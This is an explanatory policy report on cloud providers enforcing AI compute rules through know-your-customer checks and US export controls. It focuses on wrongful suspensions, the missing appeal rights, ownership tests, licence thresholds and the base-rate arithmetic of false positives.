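# Wrongful Suspensions and Appeal Rights When Cloud Providers Enforce AI Rules

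## Why cloud providers are proposed as enforcers of AI rules

AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Since 2023, some policy researchers have argued that these companies should help enforce AI rules by identifying their largest customers, tracking how much computing power those customers use, and withholding service from any that break the rules. The United States has started to put parts of this into law. Any such system will sometimes cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong, and a company that loses its servers may have nothing to sell until it gets them back.

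### Terms

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train AI models (build them from data) and then run them. Engineers measure it in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. A compute provider is any company that rents out this power, from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud to the operator of one small data centre. Customers usually buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means they rent servers, storage and networks and run their own software on them. An IaaS provider therefore does not choose what runs on its machines and normally does not inspect it. Resellers buy capacity from a large provider and sell it on, so the provider may know the reseller well without knowing who the final user is.

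Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. US banks must verify the identity of their customers and of a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. For compute, KYC means verifying who the customer is, who owns it and, in stricter forms, what it intends to do with the chips.

### The 2023 proposal

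Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), though they credit Microsoft with an earlier call for something similar. They were responding to a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and US providers had no duty to verify customers' identities first. Egan and Heim preferred targeted checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, because a ban would cost American providers business. The checks would also let the government see who was building the most capable models in the US.

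The scheme would apply to customers whose compute use reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, and expected this to catch only a handful of models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer at that level could afford the paperwork. If a customer's compute needs were unclear in advance, the provider would track its total use, set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and terminate access if the customer reached the threshold without completing the check.

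The check would resemble the one a bank runs on its customers. A customer would provide proof of incorporation, lists of its directors and board members, and a general description of what the compute was for. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would also provide dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers.

The provider would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles defined by the government and report any match. Some of the factors that Egan and Heim list are matters of legal record, such as being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations under export restrictions. Others are only proxies: a senior manager with a current post at a research institution in a country of concern, internet addresses or heavy data traffic there, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than leading models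 typically need. None of these proxies is an offence, yet a start-up whose co-founder still holds a post at a Chinese university would match one of them.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop service to any entity that violated the scheme. Separately, export rules would bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to Entity List companies that lacked a licence. The same check could later include other conditions, such as requiring developers to follow safety and cybersecurity standards, if the government made those standards mandatory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending the scheme into a worldwide legal duty to deny above-threshold compute to every unverified user, with identities checked against global watchlists.

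### Four roles for a provider

A year later, a larger group including Egan and Heim proposed broader responsibilities for providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. The paper gives providers four roles.

A cloud provider can act as a securer, protecting models and data from theft and attack, and as a record keeper, tracking how much computing each customer uses. These records help investigators after an incident. Providers already do most of this for their own purposes, especially billing.

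As a verifier, the provider actively checks the customer's identity, what the customer is running (such as training a large model or serving one to users) and how much compute that work uses. If a developer has declared several small training runs, for example, the provider checks whether the developer's usage matches that declaration. As an enforcer, the provider responds to violations by restricting or ending access. Heim and colleagues want to keep the two roles distinct because a provider may cut off a customer based on information from elsewhere, such as police intelligence, and a violation that the provider finds may call for a milder response.

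### Why the cloud, and where the argument is weak

Behind both proposals lies the physical scale of large AI work. In a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, worked out what it would take to train a model with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Total compute is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice, times the seconds it runs. With Nvidia's H100 chip at 40% utilisation for 60 days, the sum is roughly:

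48,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

Training at this scale would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen actors who had done so, and thought a provider would be unlikely to miss one.

But a developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to monitor it. Meta, for example, trained Llama and Llama 2 on private clusters (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, 2024). Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to in-house compute, but they concede that a firm that is both developer and provider has a strong incentive to report falsely, so they propose whistleblower schemes and direct inspection. Large-scale compute also matters less once someone else has paid to train the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports the argument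 that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made the cloud checkpoint partly obsolete. Enforcement through cloud providers therefore works mainly on developers who rent compute, and these are also the only developers a provider can suspend by mistake.

The second premise is that few companies rent out chips in the necessary numbers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large clouds, three American and three Chinese, which hold the great majority of the public cloud market. In October 2023 those six had data centre regions in 39 countries and offered AI chips in 30 of them. A regulator with authority over a handful of companies could therefore reach most of the market. The rest, which includes private clusters whose owners rent them out, is harder to see. One expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues guessed that chips imported into China against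 export controls end up in private clusters, where they attract less notice. A customer can also move to a country with laxer rules, or split its work among several providers so that none sees the total, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses.

Heim and colleagues give a good reason why developers would struggle to hide a training run by splitting it across providers. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer hiding a next-generation model would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster to spare. This reasoning does not apply to running a finished model, which Heim and Egan note is easy to spread across data centres. To catch splitting, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers would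 need a platform for sharing information about customers. Such a platform would also spread mistaken suspicions, so a customer wrongly dropped by one provider could be refused by the others.

The third premise, that providers can meter computing use, is the most solid. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can do the multiplication above for any customer without opening the customer's files. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that they do this for every customer and send the totals to the government or accredited auditors twice a year. But the total gives only an upper limit on what a customer could have run. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that development involves repeated trials, so a project's total may be two to four times the compute of the final training run. A customer's billed compute can therefore pass the threshold even if the customer never trained a model of that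 size.

To find out what the chips were doing, a provider must either read the customer's code and data, which its contracts generally forbid, or infer it from external signs such as power draw and network traffic. Some providers now sell "confidential computing", hardware that keeps a customer's work encrypted even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope the same hardware will one day let innocent customers clear themselves by proving facts about their work without revealing the rest, though nobody had yet validated this in commercial use. Classifiers that use external signs have told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions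 whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable.

Finally, cloud providers can cut off access. A government that has let a chip leave the country can no longer control its use, whereas rented compute can be "restricted or shut off at any stage", as Heim and Egan put it. This feature attracts policymakers most, and it is also the most dangerous one for a customer who is wrongly suspected. Heim and colleagues rate action against a whole account as highly feasible and already in wide use. Action against a particular model is not currently possible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data. A provider that suspects one model among a customer's many projects may therefore have no reliable way to stop only that model.

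Together, the premises make a strong case for monitoring the largest rented training runs, which are few and easy to spot. The case is weaker for smaller runs and for models already in use, where there are the most customers and the signs are hardest to interpret.

### What a provider could do to a customer

The table lists the measures in the two proposals, roughly from mildest to harshest, with the likely harm each would do to an innocent customer.

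| Measure | What the provider does | Cost to a customer under false suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | Requests ownership records, a statement of purpose or evidence of what ran | Staff time; disclosure of business information |
| Limit use | Slows access, reduces the number of chips or stops one workload | Delay, perhaps a missed launch |
| Report | Passes the case to a regulator or other authority | An investigation, possibly without the customer's knowledge |
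| Suspend | Cuts off service, reversibly | No working product until service resumes |
| Terminate | Closes the account for good | A move to another provider, if one will take the customer |

Heim and colleagues also mention fines. A report to the government leaves the servers running, but the provider cannot take it back once it is on file, and it may do more lasting damage than a two-day suspension, so the order of these measures is not a strict scale of harm. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider might limit workloads that raise red flags "pending further investigation", comparing this to a bank temporarily flagging a payment. The limits would then disrupt the customer's work before anyone had established a violation.

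### What the proposals say about mistakes

Egan and Heim do not discuss wrongful denials, and their scheme has no appeal, notice of reasons or compensation. The closest it comes to a right of reply is that a customer whose funding is of unclear origin might have to explain the source or lose access. Providers would keep records of each denial, but these would be for investigators and for demonstrating the providers' own compliance. Regulators would impose "non-trivial penalties" on providers that deliberately failed to comply, but the proposal sets no penalty for cutting off the wrong customer, so a provider in doubt would have a reason to refuse.

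In their comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan ask for indicators that identify large training runs and reliably exclude everything else, to reduce the risk of flagging benign activity. They do not say what should happen when an indicator fails.

Heim and colleagues warn that even the 5% error rate of the 95% accurate classifiers may be too high in practice, given what could follow from a false report to a regulator. They recommend a closer look wherever the classifier's confidence is low. They mention redress only briefly, when discussing new US powers to halt training or deployment, where they write that the regulatory scheme should have "a process for appeal and corrective action". They do not say who would hear the appeal, how quickly, or whether service would continue in the meantime. Their list of remaining work on enforcement includes formal rules on access to compute,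 channels between providers and regulators, and a division of authority between government and industry, but not a channel between providers and the customers they have cut off.

The omission is easier to understand given how few customers Egan and Heim had in mind. A company that spends $350 million on one training run has lawyers and access to the provider's management, and can probably resolve a misunderstanding directly. Checking every cloud customer would also produce far more mistakes than checking a dozen such companies. But Egan and Heim also suggested light checks on all IaaS customers below the stricter tier, and they expected more customers to cross the threshold as training runs doubled in size every six to twelve months. A small company flagged by the lighter check would not have the same lawyers or access to management.

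Heim and colleagues presented their work as a way to start a debate, not as a blueprint ready for use. The Trump administration repealed the executive order they used as a case study in January 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026), but binding rules have followed. In January 2026, a US rule in the Federal Register made certain chip exports to China conditional on "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to a company that has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) does (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

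## What the law now asks providers to check

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that is the closest the United States has come to a general duty on cloud providers to identify their customers. Two export rules issued in 2026 do bind companies, but they are narrower, applying only when advanced chips leave the country or change use abroad. The checks they require are also harder, because companies must find out who ultimately controls the customer and who else might reach the chips through it, while the 2024 proposal was mainly about who the customer was.

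### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names to attack American targets. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. The department took three years to publish a draft. By then, President Biden's AI order had added two duties. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

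Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. For a company, it would also identify the beneficial owners, anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. It would then check documents or other records until it could reasonably believe it knew who these people were. Only foreign customers would go through the full check, but the provider would need some information from every customer to determine who is foreign.

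The programme would also have to cover the cases in which verification failed. Commerce listed four things for the provider to settle in advance:

- when to refuse to open an account;
- on what terms a customer could use an account while the provider was still checking;
- when to close the account, or take another measure such as extra monitoring, once the attempts had failed;
- what other account management or "redress" to offer customers whose identity it could not verify or whose information might have been compromised.

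The first three items closely follow the rule for American banks. The fourth item in the bank rule covers when to file a suspicious activity report on the customer, and Commerce replaced it with redress for the customer. The redress provision was weak, because Commerce set no deadline and named nobody to decide disputes. Each provider would write its own programme, so a web form might have been enough. The second item could help an innocent customer more, because it lets the provider keep the servers running during the check.

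The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, told Commerce in its comments that the proposal lacked a safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions). A provider could run its checks in good faith and still worry about penalties if a bad customer got through. The Coalition expected this to push providers into over-enforcement. Its members would have paid for the checks, so it had good reason to stress the costs, but Egan and Heim's scheme would also have given providers an incentive to over-enforce.

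The Coalition also pointed out that a presidential advisory committee had doubted whether KYC would work. Hackers can buy stolen identities, so a criminal with good stolen documents may pass a check that an honest small company with untidy paperwork fails.

Commerce had estimated that a check would take 20 minutes, while the Coalition pointed out that banks' reviews of their customers take 31 to 210 days. The first figure probably measures working time and the second elapsed time, since a bank's file can sit open for weeks while the customer looks for a document. But even if a provider spends only 20 minutes on a start-up's file, a 31-day wait for an account still costs the start-up a month.

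The proposal appears to have stalled. Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office in January 2025, and the repeal of his AI order that month removed the basis for the duties on resellers and AI training. The repeal did not affect the 2021 order, so Commerce could still finish the part on identity checks. Because the rule is only a proposal, neither its duty to verify nor its promise of redress is enforceable.

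### Chips sold to China

In a rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, changed how it reviews applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny these applications. According to the Federal Register notice, it would now consider them case by case if the exporter certified, with supporting data, that the sale met a list of conditions.

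One condition is that the buyer in China or Macau, typically the importing customer or a distributor, must run the "rigorous" KYC procedure mentioned earlier. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026), a law firm's summary, the buyer must vet its own customers and users so that no unauthorised party gains remote access to the chips, particularly parties on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. The rule also requires a list of certain remote users. The exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access, even remotely or after the sale, although some future users may still be unknown to both companies.

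A Chinese data centre operator can easily search the US lists for a customer's name, although common names will produce false matches. Ties to a military are harder to check. A university laboratory may have published one paper with a military institute, or rent rooms in the same building, and the operator has to decide whether either fact counts as a tie. If it cannot decide, it can refuse the customer and protect its supply of chips, or accept the customer and put that supply at risk. The licence is between the exporter and the US government, so a customer that the operator turns away would have to dispute the refusal with the operator, under whatever their contract allows.

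Under the January rule, a company in Shanghai could now hope for case-by-case review, but the Bureau, oddly, kept its presumption of denial for the same company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Being in Singapore did not help the subsidiary, because the Bureau looks at the ultimate parent.

### The ultimate-parent test

Both of the 2026 rules use this test. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in the Bureau's "Country Group D:5". Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong. In the rest of this section, a "covered company" is one that meets this test.

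The test predates both rules. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) traced it to 17 November 2023, when exporters first needed a licence to supply advanced chips to covered companies located outside the listed countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement to another part of the regulations as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement remained in place because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could reasonably have wondered whether the test still applied, and the Bureau took a year to confirm that it did, even though the test determines whether a customer may receive chips at all.

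To apply the test, a provider has to trace a customer's ownership to its ultimate parent. Suppose a software company in Dublin wants to rent chips in Malaysia. A Dutch holding company owns it, and a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The ultimate parent is in China, so a provider that checks only the customer's address and direct owner will get the answer wrong.

Suppose the Dutch company is at the top and a Shenzhen investment fund holds 20% of its shares. On an ordinary reading, the ultimate parent is Dutch and the customer is not covered. But under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters must also look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. The provider will discover the fund and have to decide what its stake means, considering, for example, whether the fund appoints directors or can veto a sale. The 2024 proposal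 at least gave providers a percentage to work with. Headquarters can be just as unclear, for instance when a start-up founded in Hangzhou has moved its registered office and chief executive to Singapore, but not most of its engineers.

Even when the test gives a clear answer, the provider learns little from it about what the customer is doing. A Chinese-owned hospital group that trains a model to read X-rays is a covered company, and a provider that treats it as one has applied the law correctly. The harm to such a customer comes from the breadth of the rule, and an appeal limited to whether the provider applied the rule correctly will not remedy it.

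### Renting chips abroad

For years, US export controls largely did not cover rented computing. The Bureau advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This gap prompted Egan and Heim's proposal. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows it by adding section 744.24 to the regulations.

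The new section regulates the supply of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. The requirement covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It applies whichever country the data centre is in, and whether the company's access is direct or indirect, such as through a reseller.

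The duty falls first on whoever ships the chips, such as a manufacturer or distributor, and passes to the data centre if the use changes later. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips to serve European customers and a year later began renting a large block of them to a covered company, its owner or operator would then need a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a holder who took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but the firm notes that suppliers cannot rely on that exemption here.

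These rules still fall short of a general know-your-customer (KYC) mandate. An American provider that rents a chip in Virginia to a Chinese-owned customer does not appear to need a licence under section 744.24, because the chip stays in the country. A foreign data centre with only a few dozen chips cannot reach the threshold. Larger data centres outside the United States and their suppliers have the most checking to do.

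Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the declared user). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Brazilian start-up that rents from a Brazilian provider may therefore wait longer for new capacity than a competitor in the same city that rents from an American cloud, even though neither is suspected of wrongdoing.

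### What counts as knowledge

In export law, "knowledge" includes both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them. A data centre therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask, and the Bureau expects "robust due diligence" in any case.

This standard leaves some room for honest mistakes. If a customer supplies forged ownership records and the provider has no reason to doubt them, the provider can argue that it lacked knowledge. Cases are harder when the provider does have doubts. Suppose a customer's records list a Cayman Islands holding company and the customer says its investors are confidential. The provider must decide how likely a Chinese parent has to be before the probability counts as "high". A cautious lawyer will set that threshold low, so more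 legitimate customers who only want to keep their investors' names private will exceed it.

The penalties also give providers a reason to turn away doubtful customers. The Bureau says it will consider placing foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily prohibiting exports to them. Either measure could threaten the whole business of a data centre that depends on American chips, while turning away one customer costs it only that customer's rent.

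### How large a customer has to be

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

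Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them are enough.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small compared with those used for the largest training runs. Heim and Egan described a run in 2023 that needed 48,000 H100s for 60 days, which would take 760 chips more than ten years. At the $5 per chip-hour they used, renting 760 chips costs about $2.7 million a month. Most start-ups can't afford that, but a mid-sized company can, and there are far more mid-sized companies than the dozen or so developers the early KYC proposals were aimed at.

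TPP is also a measure of speed, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week therefore appears to exceed the threshold, as does one that keeps them for a year and does about fifty times as much computing.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or across "linked data centres", whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid it simply by spreading chips over several buildings. Modern clouds often link their data centres this way. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves covered companies from the rest.

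The Bureau's description of the rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each covered customer or to all of them together, because it refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If ten covered companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, each is far below the limit of 760, but together they have 1,000 chips. Under a combined limit, the operator could comply by dropping three of them, even though none of the three had broken a rule or increased its use. An operator may find it simpler to stop serving covered companies altogether, a reaction known in banking as de-risking. The question seems worth raising in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects for comment.

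The rule exempts only one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network displays. These do not need a licence because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. To rely on this exemption, a provider must know what the customer is running, which it normally cannot see. It could accept a written declaration, but the same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model, so a careful provider would want some way to confirm the declaration. An honest shopping site might then have to reveal more about its systems than its competitors do.

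### When the provider cannot find out

In 2024, Commerce proposed requiring providers to plan for failed verification. Section 744.24 is a licence requirement, so in practice a data centre that cannot establish who owns a customer can ask for more documents, apply for a licence in case one is necessary, limit the customer to fewer chips, or refuse service.

Limiting the customer may be the best of these for both sides. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could limit a customer it has doubts about to 700 H100s while it investigates, and the customer would keep its product running. If the threshold is a total, this works only where the data centre has few other covered customers. A licence application preserves more of the service but takes time, and applicants cannot tell from the Bureau's promise of case-by-case review which applications will succeed.

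Time is shortest for existing customers. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to covered companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". The export regulations separately allow the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, and officials can pause that period while they wait for missing information. Even an application filed on the first day could be pending at the deadline. The operator would then have to choose between cutting off a customer that nobody had found to have done anything wrong and risking its own future supply of chips.

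Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave covered companies remote access. An operator that relied on the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 advice now has reason to worry about customers it accepted in good faith. If it is worried, it is unlikely to give those customers the benefit of the doubt.

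### What the customer is owed

Cloud customers had no chance to comment before the rule took effect because Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Congress has also exempted export rules from much of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. Unusually, the Bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so the agency that will receive the comments did not draft the text.

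Once the rule is in force, suppliers and data centres owe their duties under it to the government. The customer supplies the documents, but the data centre or the exporter applies for the licence, and the customer may never see the application or learn why it failed. The export regulations let a person appeal within the Commerce Department if an action by the Bureau directly and adversely affects them. But if a data centre refuses a customer because the customer's ownership records look doubtful, that is a private business decision, so the customer has no Bureau action to appeal.

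## What a false positive is and why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is an innocent customer whom a provider flags or sanctions as a violator. The term comes from medical and security testing, where it means a positive result when the condition is absent. A cloud provider can wrong customers in other ways too, and a safeguard against one kind of wrong often does not prevent the others.

### Kinds of error

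A provider can mistake one person for another. Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur checks the directors of a new customer, a translation company in Lisbon, against the US lists of prohibited parties and finds that one of them, Maria Lopes, has the same name as a money launderer. If somebody compared their birth dates, they could tell within a minute whether she was the person listed.

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, made this mistake on a large scale. It sold an alert that marked consumers as a "potential match" to the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other barred persons. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021), the software compared only first and last names and ignored birth dates and middle initials. In 2011 a California car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez on credit because of such an alert. The class in the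 U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) had 8,185 members, and TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

A provider can also identify the right company and get its owner wrong. Suppose a start-up in Singapore makes scheduling software for ports. Its two founders own 70%, and a venture fund in Hangzhou owns the other 30%. The provider's software traces ownership only through corporate shareholders, so it ignores the founders, follows the fund's stake and reports a Chinese ultimate parent. On an ordinary reading of the export rules, the start-up has no such parent. It would probably also pass the test that the AI developer Anthropic applies to its customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies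 controlled from places such as China, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A 30% stake would not bar the start-up unless the fund also had rights that amounted to control.

The start-up's Singapore address will not help its case. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore exist to get around US controls. A reviewer who has read such reports has good reason to check the start-up more closely, but may also be quicker to accept the software's flag.

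Sometimes the owner is clear but the provider misjudges the activity. A Chinese-owned clothing retailer in Jakarta rents 800 chips to train a recommender system, which the November rule exempts. The provider's monitoring software correctly detects that the chips are training a model, but the provider assumes the model is a large language model and cuts the retailer off. Better software of the same kind would not prevent this error, because the provider wrongly assumed that the training was forbidden.

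When an account is hijacked, the abuse is real but the customer is innocent. For example, a thief might find an animation studio's access key in a file the studio accidentally published, and use it to rent several hundred chips for a company on the Entity List. The provider has strong reason to stop that workload at once, but much less reason to close the studio's account, delete its files and report it as a sanctions evader. If the provider's statistics record only whether forbidden activity took place, this case will count as a success.

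A customer can also lose its account over a minor violation. Suppose a provider's terms give customers 30 days to update their address, and a company that moves offices takes six weeks. If the provider closes the account, its finding is correct, but the company loses its servers for updating an address late.

The last kind of harm affects people who were never suspected of anything. If the late company runs the appointment system for 40 dental clinics, the clinics lose their calendars when the company loses its servers. Something similar happened when Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US export control directive in June 2026. In the client alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told businesses to look for internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows that called the two models. No one had misidentified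 those businesses. A count of wrongly suspended accounts leaves such people out, so it understates the damage whenever the suspended customers have customers of their own.

### A wrong decision or a wrong rule

In most of these cases, someone misapplied a rule. The rule itself can also be bad, as when a provider follows it correctly by refusing the Chinese-owned hospital group whose model reads X-rays.

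In *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (1996), legal scholar Frederick Schauer and economist Richard Zeckhauser separate the question of whether a charge is true from the question of whether it should matter to the decision. They argue that people confused the two during the 1992 US presidential campaign when they discussed newspaper reports about Bill Clinton's sex life. Those who thought the subject irrelevant often attacked the evidence as well.

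The same confusion can distort error rates. To count false positives, a provider must first decide who is innocent, and it will normally judge that by the rule. If a rule bars every company whose co-founder holds a post at a Chinese university, and the provider bars exactly those companies, its false positive rate is zero even if many of them are harmless. In the calculations below, "innocent" means innocent under the rule as written, so the figures exclude the harm a bad rule does.

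### The arithmetic of flags

A check can turn out in four ways:

| | The customer is a violator | The customer is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The provider flags the customer | True positive | False positive |
| The provider does not flag the customer | False negative | True negative |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. The detection rate is the share of violators whom the provider flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent customers whom it flags. Each is calculated from one column. Precision, the share of flagged customers who are violators, is calculated from the top row. A false positive rate of 1% means that the provider flags one in every hundred innocent customers. Far more than 1% of flags can still be wrong, because innocent customers may vastly outnumber violators.

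Bayes' rule connects the two. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate (the share of customers who are violators before any check), then:

precision = (d × b) ÷ [(d × b) + f × (1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of all customers who are violators and get flagged. The denominator also includes the share who are innocent but get flagged.

The next table applies the same check to two groups of customers. The check flags 90% of violators and 1% of innocent customers. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones.

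| | Every customer | Large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Violators | 50 | 20 |
| Base rate | 0.005% | 1% |
| Violators flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Innocent customers flagged | about 10,000 | about 20 |
| Precision | about 0.45% | about 48% |

The check flags about 222 innocent customers for every violator it flags in the first column, and about one in the second. It is equally accurate in both columns, and only the share of customers who are violators differs. For half the flags in the first column to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000 innocent customers.

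If the 50 violators include the 20 large ones, a provider that checks only large customers never checks the other 30. That may be acceptable under a rule aimed at huge training runs, but probably not under one aimed at hackers, who need few chips.

Computer security researchers met this problem long before AI rules existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms limit how well a system can detect break-ins more than missed attacks do, because nearly all network activity is innocent. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that people still did not seem to understand how low a false alarm rate had to be to count as low.

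The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the fullest study of the trade-off, examined polygraph screening of staff in US security agencies. In one of its calculations, a test catches half of those who lie. Someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the people tested are guilty, as in a criminal investigation with good suspects, but a 0.4% chance if one person in 1,000 is guilty. The report found that the base rate affected the ratio of false to true positives far more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it.

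Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the test then misses more of the guilty. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement by the committee's chair, describes an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the agency sets the test to catch eight spies, about 1,600 people fail it. If it sets the test so that only about 40 people fail, it catches two spies. The committee rejected both options for employee screening and advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

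### How well software recognises a workload

The 1% in the table is a round number. Researchers have published measured rates for one kind of check, software that works out what a chip is doing from outside signs.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Without access to the customer's code or data, it classifies the chip's work as either training a model or something else, such as running a finished model, rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Across nine chip models, it was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training.

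When the software reported training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but about 62% of the 1,404 runs in the experiment were training runs. That proportion is sensible for building a classifier but a poor guide to a provider's ordinary customers. If only 1% of the runs had been training, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that only about 25% of the training reports were correct. Training is also lawful in nearly all cases, so even a correct report falls far short of showing a violation.

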